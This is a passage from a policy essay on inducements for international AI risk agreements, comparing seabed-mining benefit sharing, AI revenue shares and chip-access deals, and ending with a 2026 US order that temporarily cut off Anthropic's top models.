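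That also limits what can be learned from the case about inducements. Most of these countries gave up very little by agreeing not to mine on their own. Their main concessions were elsewhere in the Convention, for example on the right of foreign warships to pass through straits. Negotiators treated the whole text as one package, which also gave coastal states control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Many governments valued that control far more than nodules, so we can't tell from their signatures how much they valued the Enterprise.

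Dennis and colleagues identify a similar wish for self-determination in AI. Most countries may come to depend on foreign systems while having little influence over how companies develop them. Cash does little to address this, because a vote over a leading AI developer is not normally for sale. A jointly owned developer could therefore be worth more to these countries than its budget suggests, but only if its members really controlled it.

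### The refusal and the 1994 agreement

The Enterprise once had American support. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, offered to help finance it and provide technology if private companies could mine alongside it. The treaty talks produced the Convention, but President Ronald Reagan rejected it. The United States voted against it in April 1982, and Britain and West Germany declined to sign it.

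Reagan's administration objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on production and the United States' limited influence over decisions. It also disliked the procedure for changing the rules. A review conference would meet fifteen years after commercial mining began. If the conference had not reached agreement after five years, three-quarters of the members could adopt amendments, which would bind everyone once three-quarters had ratified them. The amendments would not affect existing contracts, but the United States could have become subject to a system it had voted against.

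It also had an alternative. Congress had passed a law in 1980 that allowed American companies to mine the international seabed under American licences.

By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without most of the states that had the money and equipment to mine the seabed. Commercial mining had also become a more distant prospect, which made the Enterprise less valuable to its supporters. In July 1994 they accepted a second agreement that rewrote much of Part XI.

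The original terms required members to lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and to guarantee its borrowing for the rest. The 1994 agreement removed that duty. It left the Enterprise's work to the Authority's staff for the time being and required the Enterprise's first mining operations to be joint ventures. The text reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library directs the Enterprise and developing countries to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot obtain it that way, the Authority "may request" contractors and their governments to help.

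| Promise in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement | Delivered so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A joint mining company with a funded first mine | Joint ventures, with no guaranteed funding | No mining |
| Compulsory sale of technology | Open market, joint ventures or requests for help | No compulsory sales |
| Fixed shares of revenue or profit | Rates to be set later, in line with mining on land | No income from commercial mining |
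| Training by contractors | Kept | 237 certificates from 2022 to 2025 |

Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial states then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. Only one of the four promises survived intact, and it cost industrial states the least. Developing countries lost the Enterprise in its original form, but none left, which suggests that other parts of the package mattered more to them by then.

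### Training for an industry that has not started

Contractors pay for the training and negotiate each programme with the Authority as part of an exploration contract. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Contractors' training programme*, the training should give people from developing countries enough operational expertise to take part in deep-seabed mining. The Authority certified 69 trainees in December 2025, bringing the total since 2022 to 237 people from more than 45 countries, or about five per country over four years (International Seabed Authority, 2025).

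The International Seabed Authority reports that seven contractors offered 33 training places between July 2025 and March 2026. Its *Selection of candidates for training programmes under plans of work for exploration* (July 2026) lists another 39 from eleven contractors and gives details of the 35 that had been filled. The 35 attracted 339 applications, nearly ten for each place, though some people applied more than once. Eight trainees would spend ten days on board with a Polish expedition, ten would take two-week theoretical courses in Russian programmes, and the longest placements were three months. The 35 placements total about 38 months of training. Eight of them went to people from Bangladesh.

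Contractors do offer longer training, including master's fellowships, and the demand for places shows that people value them. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, calls the programme one of the clearest examples of the common heritage in action. But even at an assumed and generous $20,000 each, 237 places would be worth $4.7 million, a fifth of what the hypothetical mine above would have paid in its first year.

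The training has been reliable because each contractor wants an exclusive exploration right that most of the world recognises, and the Authority can write training into the contract before granting that right. The Authority can't collect a share of revenue until commercial mining begins, and it had still not authorised any by September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

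### American licences outside the treaty

The first seabed mine to earn revenue may owe the Authority nothing. In the White House's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for the international seabed under the 1980 law. In January 2026 NOAA, the American ocean agency, issued a rule that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit at the same time (*Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026).

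The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, has applied for both. The agency found the company's application fully compliant on 28 April, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery*. Conservation groups sued in September over the agency's handling of the company's separate application to explore. In November the company expected a decision on the mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

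This is awkward for the Authority because the company has also worked within its rules. Two of the company's subsidiaries signed exploration contracts, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, in areas the Authority had reserved for developing countries. One of them, Tonga Offshore Mining, offered two of the training places in the July report, so the same corporate group has been training people under the treaty while asking for a permit outside it. In early 2026 the Authority was investigating whether contractors had broken their obligations, according to Mondaq's *Deep Sea Mining in 2026*.

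Parties to the Convention have agreed not to recognise mining rights acquired outside it, which weakens an American permit. This could make some buyers and investors nervous, but the company still applied.

Trump's order also called for a report on whether an "international benefit-sharing mechanism" would be feasible. White & Case's *New Executive Order Seeks to Increase American Extraction of Minerals* says the United States may be setting itself up as an alternative to the Authority. If so, developing countries might get some money from American-licensed mines, but on terms that Washington could change. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

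### From mining royalties to the Windfall Clause

The idea of sharing AI's income in this way goes back to *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The threshold might be 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which today would be more than $1 trillion a year. Signing would have a low expected cost because a company's profits would probably never reach that level, and if they did, it could easily afford to pay.

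The clause was meant to spread AI's benefits, so it set no conditions on the countries that received the money. It also depends on profit, so a large but unprofitable company would pay nothing. Later proposals involve governments more directly. Dennis and colleagues list transfers of company profits or tax revenue, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. A government could also link payments to the earnings of a whole group of AI companies, so that recipients wouldn't depend on one firm's success.

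### One per cent of an AI company's revenue

Suppose an AI company such as Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in one quarter. It would owe $170 million for that quarter if it had promised 1 per cent of its revenue, but nothing if it had promised any share of its operating profit.

Divided equally among 130 developing countries, the $170 million for one quarter comes to $1.3 million each. If revenue stayed at the same level for a year, each country would get $5.2 million, enough for about 260 training places at an assumed price of $20,000 each. An institute that trained 2,000 people a year at that price would cost $40 million a year, so the $170 million would fund it for more than four years. The $170 million also exceeds the value of the 5,000 training places that China has pledged over five years, which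 would be $100 million at the same price.

The sum still looks small compared with the limits in a risk agreement. In the worked example at the start, the state with no frontier programme joins if the offer is worth at least $15 million a year. Paying every country that much would take about 3 per cent of the company's revenue, or 1 per cent from each of three companies of the same size. The ambitious middle power wanted about $3.2 billion a year, so it would refuse even if it received the entire $680 million, leaving nothing for the other 129 countries.

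If revenue rose tenfold, the same 1 per cent would pay $1.7 billion a quarter. This potential for growth is the main advantage of a revenue share over a fixed payment. It can also settle the kind of disagreement that an ozone-style fund could not, without either side having to persuade the other. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI boom in which its share would pay $10 billion a year, while the offering state puts the chance at 1 per cent. The government values the promise at $500 million a year, but the offering state expects it to cost $100 million.

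Companies would object to paying a revenue share while they are losing money. In this example the payment would increase the company's operating loss for the quarter by 30 per cent. Profit is a fairer base but easier to dispute. A company can report an operating profit but a net loss after interest, tax and accounting charges, so a treaty that promised a share of "profit" would have to specify which figure to use. Revenue is simpler for a company that sells little except AI, but Google also puts AI into its search engine and office software, and somebody would have to decide how much of the income from those products came from AI.

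A revenue share would also give its recipients a reason to vote for looser limits on frontier AI, because strict limits might reduce AI companies' income and therefore the payments. The seabed Authority has a similar problem, because it must protect the ocean floor from an industry whose payments are supposed to fund it.

### Who could make the payers pay

A company could make its promise in a contract that recipients could enforce in court. That would deal with a simple refusal to pay, but it would help less if the company went bankrupt or moved its best models into a new firm that had never signed.

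The company's home government could collect the money as a tax, which would be harder to avoid because tax inspectors already examine the accounts. But the government would have to pass the money on every year. A later Congress could repeal the tax or keep the proceeds, and no foreign court could stop it. Kissinger's offer to the Enterprise lasted only until a president with different views took office.

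An international AI body would have more leverage if it had something to withhold, as the seabed Authority has exploration rights. Its members might agree to buy AI only from companies that paid it. Any country can also tax AI sales to its own customers without permission, though poor countries would raise little this way because they buy little. The Metals Company's application in Washington shows that the power to withhold is limited when a powerful government is willing to license a company on easier terms.

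The promise to share revenue would be least reliable when the payments due were largest. A state whose companies earned trillions from AI might also have such a large military and economic lead that nobody could punish it for stopping the payments. In the participation condition, p would fall just as V became large. A recipient that foresees this will discount the payments it would be owed in a boom, which are what made a revenue share attractive.

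It would help if companies paid in advance, by transferring shares to an independent trust when the agreement began. The trust could then pay only the states that kept to their limits. This would give members a continuing reason to comply, which training can't do once they have received it. The trust would get no dividends while the companies made losses, though it could sell some of the shares. The companies' home government might still freeze the shares, and a state worried about that might prefer to receive computer chips installed on its own territory.

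## Access to AI chips and models in exchange for restrictions

Since 2023 the United Arab Emirates has been negotiating with the United States for AI chips to use on Emirati territory. The Emirates is rich and already has a university devoted to AI, so offers of money or training would not have tempted it much. But it could not buy Nvidia's best processors without American permission. It dropped Chinese suppliers and accepted American security rules to get them. This is the clearest case so far of a state accepting restrictions in return for access to AI, though none of the restrictions limits how powerful a system the Emirates may build.

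### Chips for the Emirates

G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser. It used equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that chips sold to G42 would help China, and from late 2023 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company couldn't work with both the United States and China and was removing its Chinese hardware. G42's investment fund soon sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

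In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, to remove Chinese equipment and to follow security rules that the companies had worked out with both governments.

A much larger deal followed when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The two governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to stop chips from being diverted to other countries, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement on the number of chips, but far fewer had arrived or been licensed by the end of that year.

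| Chips | For whom | Position at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 500,000 a year until at least 2027 | American companies (80 per cent) and G42 (20 per cent) | Preliminary agreement |
| Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Microsoft | In the country |
| Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Microsoft | Licensed in September |
| Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | G42 | Licensed in November |

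The A100 is an old chip, about a third as fast as the H100, a common benchmark in export rules. Microsoft's installed stock was therefore equivalent to only about 7,000 H100s. The first 200 megawatts of the campus, 4 per cent of the planned total, were due to open in 2026. After giving up Huawei, G42 waited almost two years for its own licence for 35,000 chips, so a recipient that makes concessions first may have to wait for access.

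The conditions cover whose equipment G42 uses, who may use the chips and where the chips may go. They concern security and geopolitical alignment, and don't limit how large a model G42 can train on its hardware. The chips brought the Emirates closer to joining the leaders in AI. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues had listed it with France and Canada as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities and might join the leaders.

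The G42 case shows that access to chips can persuade an ambitious government to accept restrictions, even if it has little use for a training centre. G42 gave up suppliers and investments that it valued, and the Emirates took a side in a rivalry it had tried to stay out of. Washington's ability to threaten to refuse the licences helped, as a threat had with nuclear fuel. But dropping Huawei was a much smaller sacrifice for the Emirates than dropping its AI ambitions would have been, and it dropped Huawei in order to pursue them.

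### The diffusion rule as a compute quota

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which would have set compute quotas for most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three groups and counted chips by their total processing power, which the table converts into H100 equivalents.

| Group | Examples | Limit up to the end of 2027 |
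| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States and 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No national cap |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland, the Emirates | About 50,000 per country |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none |

A government in the middle group could double its quota to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. The rule also had exceptions. An order of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. An American cloud company with a general approval could put up to 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one middle-group country, so a country could host far more compute than its quota as long as an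 American company owned it.

A quota of this kind is permission to buy chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and is worth $40,000 to a government that can't get it elsewhere (both figures are invented). Permission to buy 50,000 more is worth $500 million to that government, and the offering state pays nothing for it. On the same assumptions, permission to buy 320,000 chips over two years is worth $1.6 billion a year. That is half of what the ambitious middle power wanted in the worked example at the start, and more than fifty times the value of the institution it refused.

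Governments reacted to their tier at least as much as to their quota. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were placed in the middle tier, and the European Commission objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland also complained, and Nvidia called the rule "misguided". The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. As a result, it is not known how many governments would have signed an agreement to double their quota.

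### American policy since the withdrawal

Trump replaced the tiers with country-by-country bargaining. The Saudi company Humain got the same allowance as G42 in November 2025. The next month Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers on condition that the American government got a quarter of the revenue. The administration also wants the world to adopt American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, describes a programme to export the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and everything in between. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperate on AI supply chains.

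A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls again. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), designed it to stop Chinese companies and others from renting the chips they may not import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

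Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had joined China's AI organisation four months earlier. The stated reason for the licence requirement is smuggling, and nothing suggests that Washington was punishing them for joining, but their ministers may wonder whether it was. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company must therefore apply for chips that a nearby American data centre can get without a licence. Malaysia ends up hosting compute without having much control over it.

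### Proposals that use chips as the main inducement

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes an American-led coalition whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to non-member states. Access to chips and AI services would compensate members for the cost of regulation.

Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a certification scheme the year before. An international body would check whether a country's own regulators met common standards, much as aviation authorities check one another. Members would not sell chips to uncertified countries or import products containing AI from them. The import ban, which resembles the ozone treaty's trade rules, would hurt even a country that had found its chips elsewhere. The scheme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

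Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closest to combining access to chips with a shared institution. It proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and access and monitor compliance with safety rules. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The process would start with a registry, which might need reports from only six companies. Audits and security features built into the chips would come next, and members would begin withholding chips from countries outside the agreement only after that. A country that later complied could start buying again.

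Belfield expects some states to resent the agreement because it would divide the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Non-nuclear states have long made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which import many chips but lacked effective rules for frontier AI in 2024, might object most. Belfield also admits that China could find the plan antagonistic, though existing American controls already denied it the best chips and the plan would at least offer a way to regain access.

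Under all three proposals, a state would regulate frontier AI but could keep building it. The state would lose fairly little by accepting these limits, so a supply of chips could plausibly outweigh the loss. A ban on large training runs would require a much greater sacrifice, and chips would be an odd reward for accepting it, since those runs are the main reason governments want chips.

### Why chips persuade, and what they make possible

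Of the benefits a state could offer, AI chips are among the easiest to withhold from countries that reject the restrictions. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the scheme. The controls would apply to fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

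Chips also go out of date within a few years. A government that hoards them will soon fall behind, so suppliers keep their leverage long after the first delivery. But this argument assumes that bigger training runs will keep producing better models, and Belfield says it would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough to replace hardware. DeepSeek-R1 already needed only a twenty-fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for Belfield's closest scrutiny.

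The harder problem is that a chip allocation large enough to tempt a government would also let it train models the agreement prohibits. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. The diffusion rule's basic quota of 50,000 H100s would therefore deliver about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, a training run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about 14 hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

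Engineers may be able to build the restrictions into the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small processor that can prove what an AI chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. A recipient would get a chip that runs a hospital's software but blocks an illegal training run. However, the processor's designer could hide a switch in it. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit flaws in such a licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

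They suggest that rival blocs could design the processor together and justify every choice, or that each bloc could supply its own. A device with two processors would lock if their outputs disagreed. The second processor might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. International inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Nobody yet makes hardware to this standard, and a suspicious government would want years of testing before relying on it.

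### Owned, rented or shared

An offering state can hand over chips, rent out time on its own, or put them in a centre that members run together.

| | Chips the recipient owns at home | Remote compute | Shared centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides what runs? | The recipient | The recipient, within the supplier's terms | Members, under common rules |
| How quickly can the supplier stop it? | Over years, by withholding new chips and repairs | Within hours | It depends on the host, the owner of the machines and the voting rules |
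| Main misuse risk | Secret training runs and smuggling | Disguised use through front companies | Theft of models, and skills that members take home |

Owning chips suits a government that fears dependence, but handing over chips is also the riskiest option. With remote compute, the supplier can notice a very large training job and stop it before the model is finished. If the job takes two months, inspectors have that long to act. Most countries without a frontier programme need compute to run models and do modest research, so renting would meet their needs at little risk to anyone else, although they would have to trust the supplier.

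A shared centre could be safer than letting countries own the chips and less one-sided than renting chips to them. Its staff could review large jobs in advance, and a member that broke the rules would lose access. But a member with an urgent or secret project couldn't count on getting it approved. The United Arab Emirates, which wanted its own campus and could pay for it, would probably have seen shared access as second best.

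### The June 2026 withdrawal

Users can lose remote access to AI models in an afternoon. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an American export-control order covering its two most advanced models. Mythos 5 was available to selected partners, and Fable 5 was a more restricted version for the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

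The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and the models were available again by 1 July. Commerce can withdraw access again.

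Foreign politicians talked mostly about dependence. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects these and similar reactions from Finland and Germany. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reports that the shutdown revived the debate about relying on foreign suppliers in India, which had joined Pax Silica only in February. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, repeated almost word for word the Commission's reply to the diffusion rule, that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk".

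Other governments tried to get onto the list of exceptions. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that leaders at that week's G7 summit considered a "trusted partners" scheme for allied countries or companies. French President Emmanuel Macron discussed the options with Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told reporters that partners should help to set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The United Arab Emirates had accepted American conditions for chips two years earlier but still lost access to the models along with everyone else.

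Governments' actions were milder than their politicians' statements. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while the models were still off, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). By 1 July the Commission was looking forward to more talks about access to Mythos. A government with no good alternative can still accept an offer despite distrust. The Commission's plan for technological independence, which targets €422 billion in investment over ten years, dates from 3 June, before the order. The order also can't explain most of the roughly 135 sovereign AI projects that Kerry counts in 46 countries.

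Distrust may still persist. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance in 2013. The Obama administration changed its rules and published far more about them, yet Europe's top court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Kerry expects the Anthropic order to add to the same suspicion.

Losing a benefit can leave a state worse off than never having had it, because the state may have built services that depend on it. Suppose a government values model access at $30 million a year, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $60 million in broken services and hurried replacements. If the chance of a cut-off in any year is 10 per cent, the access is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60, or $21 million. At 30 per cent, it is worth only $3 million. The state with no frontier programme in the worked example needed about $9 million,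 so it would join in the first case and refuse in the second. Keeping a second supplier ready would reduce the $60 million loss, and the state offering access might pay for one to make its offer credible.

### Whether joint governance would prevent a cut-off

The US government could stop Anthropic's models because Anthropic is an American company and must obey American law. A council of member states would not have changed that. If the order had covered a shared laboratory in California, it would have locked out most of the laboratory's researchers, however many votes their governments had.

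Putting the centre in a neutral country would help more. The centre could own its machines and have a treaty protecting its premises, as CERN does, so no foreign official could turn the machines off. But American export rules would still apply to American technology abroad, and the United States could refuse to sell replacement chips. Members would then have a few years to find another supplier instead of a few hours, which would help a hospital more than it would help a laboratory trying to stay near the frontier.

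Access to models is a separate problem. If the centre only rents access to an American company's model, the company can end it at any time. If the centre stores a copy, cutting off access becomes much harder, but so does keeping the model secret. A state worried enough about risk to demand an agreement will hesitate to put its best model in a centre where many foreign scientists work.

Voting rules could keep suppliers from cutting off a member over an unrelated trade dispute. Suspension could require a majority of suppliers and a majority of recipients, as disputed decisions do in the ozone fund. But recipients might then use their votes to protect a member that had broken the limits, so an independent inspector's finding should probably be enough to suspend access for a short period.

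Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed after the shutdown that the EU pool its compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The group would start small, since the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. Adding Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would give it more bargaining power. American chip companies need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so a cut-off could then harm the United States too.

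### Open models and rival suppliers

A government can also protect itself by using open-weight models, which nobody can take back. Their developers publish the trained numbers that make the models work, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. An order to the developer has no effect on copies that users already have.

Free models limit how much access to a closed one is worth. Suppose the best closed model would save a health ministry $100 million a year and a free one would save it $85 million. Access to the closed model is then worth only the $15 million a year difference. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify racing. The gap matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw before the defender does. That may be why Europeans were so keen on Mythos.

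Having a second American supplier protects a customer from a commercial dispute with the first, but not from restrictions by the US government. While Mythos was unavailable, the Commission had access to a cybersecurity model from OpenAI, Anthropic's American competitor. But the US government had also pressed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages that month. Chinese models avoid that risk but make the customer dependent on China instead, unless the weights are open.

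Open models make chips more valuable, however, because people need chips to run them. An offer of compute would therefore hold its value better than an offer of model access. The main competition would come from Chinese chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that countries trying to build their own supply chains were years if not decades from succeeding, but a recipient that only wants to run models can use slower chips. If China sold enough of these to Brazil or Indonesia without conditions, the United States would get fewer concessions from them in exchange for its own chips.

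A risk agreement that limited only American companies would make model access less valuable, because a Chinese company could catch up within months. If that company published its weights, everyone would soon have a comparable model without having to accept the limits that members had accepted. To keep access valuable, the agreement would need to include the countries whose companies publish the strongest open models, above all China.
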